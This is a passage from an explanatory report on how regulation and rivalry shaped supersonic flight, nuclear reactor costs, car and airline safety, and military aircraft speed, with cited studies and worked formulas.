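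The FAA expects operators to meet this limit at first with a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and the air is usually warmer near the ground. As a shock wave moves down from the aircraft, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends upwards. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, the highest speed at which this works is:

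Maximum Mach number = speed of sound at the ground ÷ speed of sound at the aircraft's altitude

On a standard day, sound travels at about 661 knots at sea level and 573 knots at cruising altitude, so an aircraft at that altitude can fly at up to Mach 1.15, faster than the sound around it, without exceeding the speed of sound near the ground. Wind and temperature change this maximum along the route, so an operator needs accurate weather data and a way to keep the aircraft below it.

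NASA measured Mach cutoff in 1970, before the ban, using microphones fixed to a 1,527-foot tower in Nevada as fighters flew past at about Mach 1.1. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 under a special authorisation.

The FAA based the 0.11 psf figure on NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of faint Concorde booms that had reached New England after bending or bouncing through the upper atmosphere. It chose the level at which Mach cutoff had worked and only a low rumble remained, similar to background noise in a street. The agency lacked the data to derive the figure from surveys of how much noise people will tolerate.

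In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The FAA must also set noise limits for take-off and landing before a manufacturer can get a supersonic airliner certified. AIN (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish both rules by mid-2027.

Congress may also write the change into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to restore the ban. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act in March 2026 and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to National Law Review (2026), but the full Senate has yet to pass either. If neither becomes law before this Congress ends in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*, the House bill would require that no boom reach the ground. It would also hold supersonic aircraft to the newest take-off and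 landing noise limits for ordinary airliners.

### What each rule rewards

Unlike the speed ban, the proposed standard gives engineers a reason to make a boom quieter, but only if they can almost eliminate it. The table compares both rules with a possible third, which would limit how loud a boom sounds to people.

| Rule | Work that helps an aircraft fly over land | Work that does not help |
|---|---|---|
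| Ban on supersonic speed | Fuel economy below the speed of sound | Any reduction in the boom |
| Limit of 0.11 psf | Weather prediction, speed control, fuel economy near Mach 1.15 | Cutting a boom from 2 psf to 1 psf, or making it less sudden |
| Limit on perceived loudness | Shaping the aircraft to soften the boom | Further reductions below the limit |

NASA is working on softer booms with the X-59, a research aircraft whose long nose and other features keep its shock waves from merging into a conventional boom. By late October 2026 the X-59 had reached Mach 1.53, but AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that NASA had not yet begun the main noise measurements or the flights over communities. The FAA's proposal would still exclude a design like the X-59 if its boom exceeded 0.11 psf. The agency decided not to wait for an international standard for low-boom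 aircraft, which it does not expect before 2031.

Aerospace America notes that the proposed limit measures pressure, not decibels or human annoyance. Pressure is an imperfect guide to what bothers people. In tests in 1966 and 1967, volunteers outdoors found a small fighter's sharp boom more annoying than a large bomber's rounded one at the same pressure. Indoors, the bomber's boom was more likely to rattle windows. A limit on pressure alone gives engineers no reason to reduce either the sharpness or the rattling.

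Popular Science objects that the FAA is acting before any community has heard the new aircraft. This objection is less serious because the proposal prohibits softened booms above 0.11 psf. With Mach cutoff, the main danger is that the weather differs from the forecast and a full boom reaches the ground.

The standard also limits how much time airlines can save passengers. A cruise of 2,150 nautical miles across the United States takes about 70 minutes less at 660 knots, or about Mach 1.15, than at 490 knots. At the official value of a business traveller's time, that saving is worth only about $70. AviationPros gives a larger time saving for Overture, at least 90 minutes on a flight across the country. But flying at Mach 1.15 is expensive, because an aircraft like Concorde needs about as much thrust just above the speed of sound as it does at Mach 2.

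A jet that can fly at Mach 1.7 over the ocean but only about Mach 1.15 over land is still far from the product that the 1973 ban ruled out. If few manufacturers respond to the new rule, supporters of Boom's explanation could therefore argue that the rule did not fairly test the market.

### How reactor builders lose experience

Restrictions on nuclear power could raise costs in a way that a simple comparison of old and new safety rules would miss. Builders often get better at a complicated job by repeating it. They find mistakes in the drawings, train welders and establish reliable suppliers. If each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost by a fraction r, the cost of the nth reactor is:

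Cost of reactor n = cost of the first × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Suppose r is 10 per cent and the first reactor costs 100. The eighth then costs 73 and the thirty-second costs 59. If restrictions stop construction after eight reactors, the country loses the electricity from the other 24. It also pays almost a quarter more for its next reactor than it would have paid after building all 32, and the higher price discourages further orders.

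This example assumes that builders keep what they have learned. During a long pause, experienced workers retire and suppliers close or move to other products, so the next reactor may cost more than the last one. Experience also transfers poorly between designs. In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found that building similar reactors in France and the United States reduced costs only when the same firm managed the design and construction.

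### How much regulation explains

Economists usually compare reactors by *overnight cost*, the cost of construction without interest, as if the reactor were built overnight. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) lists this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries. In 2010 dollars, large American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Many American reactors still under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, cost several times as much, and some cost more than $7,000 per kilowatt.

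Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth as much by 2015 if its early rates of learning and construction had continued. That estimate is hard to believe because the early trend includes small demonstration reactors, which were expensive for the power they produced, and plants that manufacturers sold at a loss to attract customers. Even without new rules, costs would probably not have kept falling so quickly for another half-century.

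The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of the increase. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he argued that tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. New requirements added steel, concrete, pipes and cable. When regulators changed a requirement during construction, builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and paid interest on their loans during the delay.

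In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues attribute less of the rise in construction costs to safety rules. They found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, and low productivity on construction sites was another cause.

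These findings conflict less than they seem to, because regulation can raise soft costs. Inspections and redesigns take up engineers' and supervisors' time, and workers waiting for an approval look unproductive. This makes it hard to say exactly how much of the cost increase regulation caused. Some of the new requirements also made accidents less likely, so not all of the money they added to costs was wasted.

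Builders also got less practice because demand for new reactors fell. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis but much more slowly afterwards, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They had begun cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island, so the accident and the rules that followed it cannot explain the whole collapse.

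### France and South Korea

France had safety regulators too, but its costs rose much less. A single state-owned utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. The national audit office reported in 2012 that their cost, in 2010 euros, rose from €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, to €2,060 at Chooz, which entered service in 2000. Civaux, which used the same design as Chooz and opened two years later, cost only €1,370 per kilowatt.

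Before the audit, Grubler (2010) estimated in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that costs had more than tripled, and called this "negative learning". Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used the audited figures in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* and found a smaller increase. Costs rose when France moved to larger designs, but builders learned when they repeated a design.

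South Korea is the main example of falling reactor costs. Lovering and colleagues found that the overnight cost of its reactors fell by about half between the first ones, begun in the 1970s, and those begun in the late 2000s. One utility kept ordering similar reactors, usually in pairs and without a long break.

In a published reply criticising this research, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) argued that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up when construction takes too long, and that early demonstration reactors distort the trends. The Korean figures also haven't had a public audit like the one France carried out. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts in Korean reactors, so weak checks may account for some of the savings.

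The experience of France and South Korea suggests that a country can regulate reactors without the cost increases seen in the United States if it repeats a design and keeps its builders employed. It does not show that American regulation was harmless. Dozens of American utilities ordered different designs from different firms. This variety would have slowed learning under any rules, but it also meant that a new requirement could call for a separate solution at each plant.

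France later suffered from its own long pause in building reactors. It began a new reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting to spend €3.3 billion, and connected it to the grid in December 2024 at a cost of about €13 billion. In the United States, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Both projects used new designs, so lost experience was only one of their problems. Korean companies, which had kept building at home, took about eight years to build each of four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

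In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster decisions would reduce the cost of waiting, but builders would still have to train workers and find suppliers. The first few reactors could therefore be expensive even if the old rules caused much of the original increase in costs. The price of later reactors would be better evidence of how much the rules mattered.

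## How safety became a requirement in cars and aircraft

Car crashes are much more common than reactor accidents, so it is easier to count how many a safety rule has prevented. In 1966, crashes killed about 39,000 people in American cars and light trucks. Driving and flying both became much safer over the following decades. Carmakers made many of their improvements only after Congress passed a safety law. Airlines and aircraft makers also had to obey regulators, but they had stronger reasons of their own to prevent crashes and share what they learned from them.

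### Whether safety could sell

Ford used safety to advertise its 1956 models. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet, which had a new V8 engine, advertised speed and outsold Ford that year. For years afterwards, carmakers cited Ford's campaign as proof that safety did not sell.

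The sales figures are poor evidence that safety does not sell. Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1956, but it had done so by a wider margin in 1955, before Ford's safety campaign. Ford also cut back its safety advertising during the year, reportedly under pressure from Chevrolet's owner, General Motors. About one Ford buyer in seven is said to have ordered seat belts, a respectable share for a new option. Most buyers went without them, but they had little way to judge how much protection a belt offered because nobody published crash tests of the cars on sale.

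In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair and the car industry's attitude to safety. According to ABC17 News, he also blamed the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. Nader stressed that a crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. Engineers could make the second collision less deadly even if drivers kept making mistakes.

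General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main features the government required in those years, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, and dual braking systems. Many of the rules were performance standards, such as one that allowed the steering column to move back no more than five inches in a 30-mph crash into a barrier.

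### Seat belts, air bags and crash ratings

Requiring seat belts in cars did not make people wear them. In 1973 the government required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement the following year. Belt use remained low until New York passed the first state law requiring it in 1984 and other states followed.

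The dispute over air bags was partly responsible for the laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The government ordered carmakers in 1977 to fit air bags or belts that fastened themselves, cancelled the order in 1981, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. In a 1984 compromise, it revived the requirement but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear belts, so carmakers lobbied for belt laws. By 1990 Chrysler was advertising its air bags, although its head, Lee Iacocca, had complained to President Nixon in 1971 about the cost of safety rules. Congress passed a law making air bags compulsory in 1991.

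Crash ratings gave buyers the information that Ford's customers had lacked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started its own tests in 1995 and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that these ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024.

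Their calculation compares the share of cars rated good in each year with the share when the test began:

Lives saved = F × e × (g − g₀) ÷ (1 − e × g)

Here F is the number of deaths in the year, e is the reduction in the risk of death in a car rated good, and g₀ and g are the shares of cars rated good at the start and in that year. For people wearing belts in side crashes, e is 0.47. If 1,000 of them died in a year when the share of cars rated good had risen from 10 to 60 per cent, the formula gives 327 lives saved.

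The formula assumes that without the ratings the share would never have risen, which is unlikely because engineers were learning and regulators were tightening standards. Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the effect of some federal rules by comparing only cars with the same safety equipment. They also work for the institute whose tests they evaluate. The true number could be well below 48,000, but the tests clearly affected how manufacturers designed cars. After the institute introduced a test in which only the driver's front corner hits the barrier, some manufacturers strengthened only that side. The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017.

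*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for NHTSA, suggests how much manufacturers would have done without rules. It adds up the cost of safety equipment that was not standard in 1965, and counts equipment as voluntary to the extent that makers had installed it before the agency proposed a rule. In the average car of 1968, $258 of the $352 spent on such equipment was voluntary, in 2019 dollars. By 2019, $823 of $2,428 was voluntary. Some of the early voluntary spending was not a response to buyers, since some states had already required seat belts. For later years, the method probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, because it counts a feature as required in every car that gained it after the proposal, including cars that would have gained it anyway.

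### Counting the lives saved

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimates that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Kahane starts with the deaths that occurred and calculates how many more there would have been without each technology. Suppose 381 drivers die in head-on crashes while wearing belts in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier studies of real crashes found that air bags reduce deaths among such drivers by 25.3 per cent, so without air bags about 510 would have died. Belts reduce deaths by 42 per cent, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. The steering columns reduce deaths by 12.1 per cent, so without any of the three technologies, 1,000 would have died. Together, the three therefore saved 619 lives.

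The table shows Kahane's estimates for people in cars and light trucks.

| Year | Deaths | Estimated deaths without the technology | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 28,298 | 0.4% |
| 1966 | 39,130 | 39,465 | 0.8% |
| 1972 | 40,103 | 42,281 | 5% |
| 1984 | 30,177 | 34,935 | 14% |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 45,461 | 25% |
| 2000 | 32,241 | 54,465 | 41% |
| 2012 | 21,696 | 49,214 | 56% |

The biggest jump came between 1984 and 1988, when belt laws led millions of people to wear the seat belts already in their cars. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019.

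Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012, and vehicle technology accounts for only about half of that fall. Kahane estimates that technology alone would have cut the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level. Everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and fewer young drivers, would alone have cut it to 43 per cent. Multiplied together, the two effects leave 19 per cent of the original risk, which matches the 81 per cent fall.

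Progress has since slowed. The overall death rate was 1.17 per 100 million miles in 2017 (LibreTexts, *Automobile Safety Regulation*) and 1.10 in 2025 (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). Most of the technology protects only the people inside the car. Of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate, just 2,935 were those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their deaths are an externality, which a buyer comparing crash ratings has little reason to consider. The Congressional Research Service (2020) links a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the spread of SUVs.

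Kahane's method estimates lives saved by multiplying the deaths that occurred. If drivers in safer cars take more risks and have more fatal crashes, the method therefore counts even more lives as saved, which is a weakness when it is used in the dispute over regulation.

### Whether drivers cancel out the benefit

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that people were responding to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Engineers' studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required safety devices, but those studies assumed that people would drive as before. Peltzman thought drivers chose between safety and what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. In his view, a safer car made driving fast less dangerous, so people drove faster.

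LibreTexts models the idea simply. Let r be the risk of an accident and S the quality of the car's safety features, and suppose a driver who accepts risk r can drive with intensity S × r. If the driver's satisfaction is (1 − r) × intensity, it equals S × r × (1 − r), which is greatest when r is one half, whatever the value of S. When the safety features improve, the driver therefore uses the whole improvement to drive harder, and the risk does not change. This result depends on the assumed preferences. A driver who cares less about speed would use only part of the improvement, and we cannot tell from the theory which kind of driver is more common.

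The offset also has to be very large to cancel the benefit. Suppose a device halves the chance that a crash kills the driver. Drivers would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit. If they have 20 per cent more crashes, driver deaths still fall by 40 per cent, although pedestrians are in more danger.

Peltzman tested his argument with national statistics. He estimated how death rates from 1947 to 1965 had varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, then used the results to predict what death rates would have been up to 1972 without the new rules. Total deaths were about as high as he predicted, with fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians. This would be expected if protected drivers had become more reckless, although his comparison between states did not show the same pattern. According to the Fraser Institute's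 *Regulation* (2023), his most confidently stated conclusion was that regulation had not affected the death rate.

His data came too early to justify such confidence. Most cars on the road in 1972 were old or only partly equipped, and few people wore belts. Kahane estimates that the technology had reduced deaths by only 5 per cent, much less than the engineers' studies implied. An effect that small would be hard to detect in national totals that also depend on the economy and the number of teenage drivers.

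*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) disputed Peltzman's method. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 instead of national totals, and allowed for the vehicles' type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Peltzman's argument predicts more of these collisions. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) re-examined Peltzman's statistics and found that his result depended on how he had set up his equation.

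Belt laws offered a better test because states passed them at different times. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states between 1983 and 1997 and found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars without significantly increasing deaths among anyone else, but the benefit was smaller than the government's estimates implied. Drivers may therefore offset part of the gain from some devices, but the evidence against a complete offset is strong. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology halved the risk of death between 1983 and 2012. If drivers had cancelled out that gain, better roads, medicine and policing alone would have had to cut the death rate by more than half.

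### How aviation learns from crashes

In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of being on a flight that crashed fatally, according to Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They put the recent odds in the United States and the EU at 1 in 29 million, and attribute the improvement to increasingly strict regulation. Jet engines must also have helped, because they are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced.

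Unlike a carmaker, which declares for itself that its cars meet the rules, an aircraft manufacturer must get a regulator to approve a design before an airline can carry passengers in it. This approval is called *certification*. Under guidance that the FAA issued in the 1980s, the more harm a failure could do, the less likely it must be. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, the target is about once in a billion hours of flight. No company can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and either can do the job alone, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is correct only if the failures are independent, which they are not if a single burst pipe can disable both systems.

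When an aircraft crashes, investigators who do not work for the regulator try to find the cause. In the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made fully independent in the 1970s. It can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as well as the airline, but it can only recommend changes. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk.

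Pilots and airlines also report mistakes that did not end in a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA then paid NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty.

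MIT professor Arnold Barnett measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures, which include deliberate attacks.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
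| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has roughly halved every decade. Barnett suggests that better technology, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed, but his study does not separate their effects. In 2018–2022 the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer of his three groups of countries and 36.5 times as high in the third.

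More recent figures are less encouraging. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports 394 deaths on board in 2025, most of them in two crashes. IATA's five-year average fatality risk has barely changed since 2019. With so few fatal crashes, the lack of change could be chance, or the long improvement may have slowed.

### Why airlines shared what they knew

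Airlines compete on fares and routes but rarely claim to be safer than one another. A passenger who reads about a crash may become afraid of flying in general, so each airline suffers from its competitors' accidents. Many airlines also fly the same models, so a defect that brings down one company's aircraft probably exists in the others'. Carmakers had less reason to cooperate on safety, because a fatal crash in a Ford does not usually make people stop driving Chevrolets.

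A single airline also has too few crashes to learn from. IATA recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one in about 4.8 million. At that rate, an airline with half a million flights a year would have a fatal accident about once every ten years. By combining their reports of near misses, airlines can find a dangerous pattern before it causes a fatal accident.

In the late 1990s the US government and the industry formed a joint team to look for such patterns, and the FAA aimed to cut the fatality rate on American airlines by 80 per cent by 2007. Barnett's slides, published by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019), show that the risk of death per flight fell by 95 per cent, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

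Cooperation works less well when safety information could lose a company a sale, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines to match the fuel economy of Airbus's A320neo. The engines sat farther forward than on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, but the pilots' manuals did not describe it. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training on the new model, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any.

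MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, so its safety assessment did not treat such a malfunction as catastrophic. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the system that moved the tail, but their report left out important details. The aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, killing 189 people.

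The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the 737 MAX keep flying, although it had estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Each of the usual protections had failed in some way, and commercial pressure on Boeing to avoid new pilot training contributed to more than one of the failures. Investigators still found the cause, and the aircraft returned to service only after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and the FAA required simulator training.

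### What safety cost

Safety equipment offset only a small part of the progress in cars. The average car of 2019 carried 239 pounds of safety equipment that was not standard in 1965. In a car of about 3,500 pounds, that adds 7 per cent to the weight and, on Knittel's estimates, reduces fuel economy by about 3 per cent. Buyers' demand for more powerful engines reduced fuel economy far more.

The larger cost was money. Simons and colleagues put the total for 1968 to 2019 at just over $1 trillion, including fuel. They value the benefits at $3.7 trillion in avoided medical bills, lost work, property damage and similar costs, or $17.3 trillion counting the value people place on life and health. Both benefit figures rest on the same kind of estimate as Kahane's, so they are too high if drivers offset part of the gain. But even the $3.7 trillion could fall by two-thirds and still exceed the cost.

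In aviation, greater safety sometimes allowed aircraft to do more. American rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and later to three. Airlines could then fly more direct routes across the Atlantic and use twin-engine aircraft instead of ones with three or four engines, which saved fuel.

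### Limits on speed

Governments have also made driving safer with speed limits. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph in January 1974, mainly to save fuel during the oil crisis. Deaths in cars and light trucks fell by 20 per cent that year, although people also drove less. In 1984 the National Research Council estimated that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year and adding about a billion hours to driving time.

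At the middle of that range, the limit added about 333,000 hours, or 38 years, of travelling time for each life it saved. At $19 an hour, the official 2015 value for personal trips between cities, that time was worth $6.3 million, less than the $9.6 million that the Department of Transportation then assigned to preventing a death. On these rough figures the limit was worth keeping, even without counting the fuel it saved. But many drivers ignored it, and people in western states with long, empty roads particularly resented it. Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstate highways in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. Lee Friedman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that higher limits had caused about 12,500 deaths in the decade after the repeal.

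In the late 1980s BMW, Mercedes-Benz and other German manufacturers began to limit their most powerful cars electronically to 250 km/h (155 mph), hoping to avoid a general speed limit on the autobahn. This was restraint, since the cars could go faster, but it affected customers very little because few drivers ever have the chance to reach 250 km/h. The companies kept increasing engine power, which still improved acceleration, and some later sold packages that raised the limit.

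Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which uses cameras or maps to identify the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or gently reduces power. The requirement does not lower the car's top speed. Drivers can override the system by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time they start the car. Manufacturers may comply with just a warning sound, which many drivers find annoying, so the effect will depend on how many leave it on.

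### Conditions that made the rules work

Safety agencies could measure what their rules achieved because crashes were frequent. NHTSA has used crash records to evaluate dozens of technologies since 1975. The number of deaths in a year varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. If 1,000 drivers would normally die in a certain kind of crash, chance usually changes that by about 32, so researchers can easily detect the 121 lives saved by a better steering column. If only ten would normally die, the same improvement would save about one, which researchers couldn't distinguish from the chance variation of about three.

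Aviation has too few fatal crashes for that method, so investigators study each one in detail. Flight recorders preserve data from the last minutes, and investigators can often recover the parts that failed. The Comet was the first jet airliner. After two broke up in 1954, British engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked from fatigue, which other manufacturers could then design against. Learning from crashes in this way depends on investigators finishing and publishing their work, and IATA complains that final reports are missing for a growing number of accidents.

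Regulators also had time to correct mistakes, including their own. Early air bags inflated with enough force to kill people sitting close to them, and by the end of 1998 they had killed more than a hundred, many of them children in minor crashes. NHTSA changed its test to allow gentler air bags, and manufacturers redesigned them within a few years. People keep cars for a long time, so new technology spread slowly. This delayed the benefits but gave researchers years to compare cars with and without it. Governments could wait for evidence before writing a rule because a single crash could kill at most a few hundred people. Waiting may not be possible for AI if one failure could do much more damage.

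## When users are rivals: military aircraft and races for capability

Speed matters more to a fighter pilot, who may not survive in a slower aircraft, than to an airline passenger, who just arrives later. Air forces are rivals, and they had the money to keep buying speed after airlines stopped. Yet no air force has introduced a faster jet than the American SR-71 spy plane, which entered service in 1966.

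### How missiles reduced the value of speed

The table gives approximate top speeds.

| Aircraft | Entered service | Top speed (Mach) |
|---|---|---|
| F-100, US fighter | 1954 | 1.3 |
| F-104, US fighter | 1958 | 2.0 |
| F-4, US fighter | 1961 | 2.2 |
| SR-71, US spy plane | 1966 | 3.2 |
| MiG-25, Soviet interceptor | 1970 | 2.8 |
| F-15, US fighter | 1976 | 2.5 |
| F-22, US fighter | 2005 | 2.0 |
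| F-35, US fighter | 2015 | 1.6 |

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was planning a bomber, the B-70, that would fly at Mach 3 and about 70,000 feet, too fast and high for Soviet fighters to catch. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane at about that altitude. Making a missile fast is cheaper than making a bomber fast, because the missile flies for only a minute or so, carries no crew and needs no fuel for a return trip. Bombers could hide from radar by flying low, but the air there is so dense that the B-70 would have lost most of its advantage over the older, cheaper B-52.

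President Kennedy told Congress in March 1961 that American missiles made the B-70 bomber "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable". He kept a small research programme in case the missiles performed worse than expected, and two XB-70 prototypes flew between 1964 and 1969. The United States still wanted speed, but missiles were faster. A long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second, nearly eight times the B-70's cruising speed.

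Speed still protected the SR-71. No missile ever hit one, although the United States also avoided sending it over the Soviet Union. But it was expensive to fly, and satellites could take many of the same photographs. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 partly to stop the B-70. Western analysts thought the MiG-25 was an agile fighter until a pilot defected with one in 1976 and engineers found that it was a heavy steel aircraft with a short range.

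American designers later gave up speed for *stealth*, which means making an aircraft hard to detect. The B-1A bomber of the 1970s could reach Mach 2.2. Its successor, the B-1B, has air intakes that reflect less radar but limit it to about Mach 1.25.

### What replaced speed in air combat

In the Second World War, a pilot could see an approaching fighter from about 1.5 nautical miles away. An attacker 140 knots faster than its target could close to gun range in 35 seconds, and an early jet could do it in 21. A faster aircraft therefore had a better chance of surprising its target. By the 1991 Gulf War, American radar aircraft typically detected Iraqi aircraft when they were about 70 miles from the nearest American fighters, which gave the American pilots plenty of time to prepare.

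*Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) collects records of more than 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories since 1965. Of the 498 after late 1973, pilots won 88 per cent with missiles and 6 per cent with guns. In the Gulf War, no American aircraft exceeded 650 knots in air combat, even against targets flying at 700 knots or more. In one fight, two Iraqi fighters approached four American ones head-on at supersonic speed. A radar crew warned the Americans when the Iraqis were 15 miles, or 45 seconds, away, and the Americans destroyed both aircraft within 20 seconds.

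Flying fast can even give an enemy more warning, because it heats the aircraft and the air around it. Stillion calculates that an infrared sensor can detect an aircraft at Mach 1.8 from 3.1 times as far away as one at Mach 0.8. The faster aircraft covers that distance at only 2.3 times the speed, so the enemy gets about 1.4 times as much warning. Flying faster also uses more fuel. An aircraft that can fight 800 miles from its base when cruising at Mach 0.8 can fight only 600 miles away at Mach 1.8, even without afterburners, which burn extra fuel and which most fighters need for supersonic flight.

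Stillion concludes that large, stealthy aircraft with long-range sensors and missiles might beat traditional fighters. But his evidence comes largely from one-sided wars, and speed might be more useful in a war between equally equipped air forces. A missile travels farther when a faster aircraft launches it, and speed helps a pilot escape. The British defence institute RUSI (2018) expects better sensors to make it harder for stealthy aircraft to enter defended airspace unnoticed. It still counts speed and agility among the things that help them survive.

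The US Air Force's plans suggest that it wants to keep speed but not increase it much. In 2025 it said that its next fighter, the F-47, would exceed Mach 2, about the same as the F-22, but would be able to fight more than 1,000 miles from base, compared with the F-22's 590. Airlines redirected progress toward cheaper flights, but rivalry led air forces to redirect it toward whatever would help them win. A fighter's capability had always meant its ability to win fights, and speed had become a poor measure of that.

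### Smaller warheads and better aim

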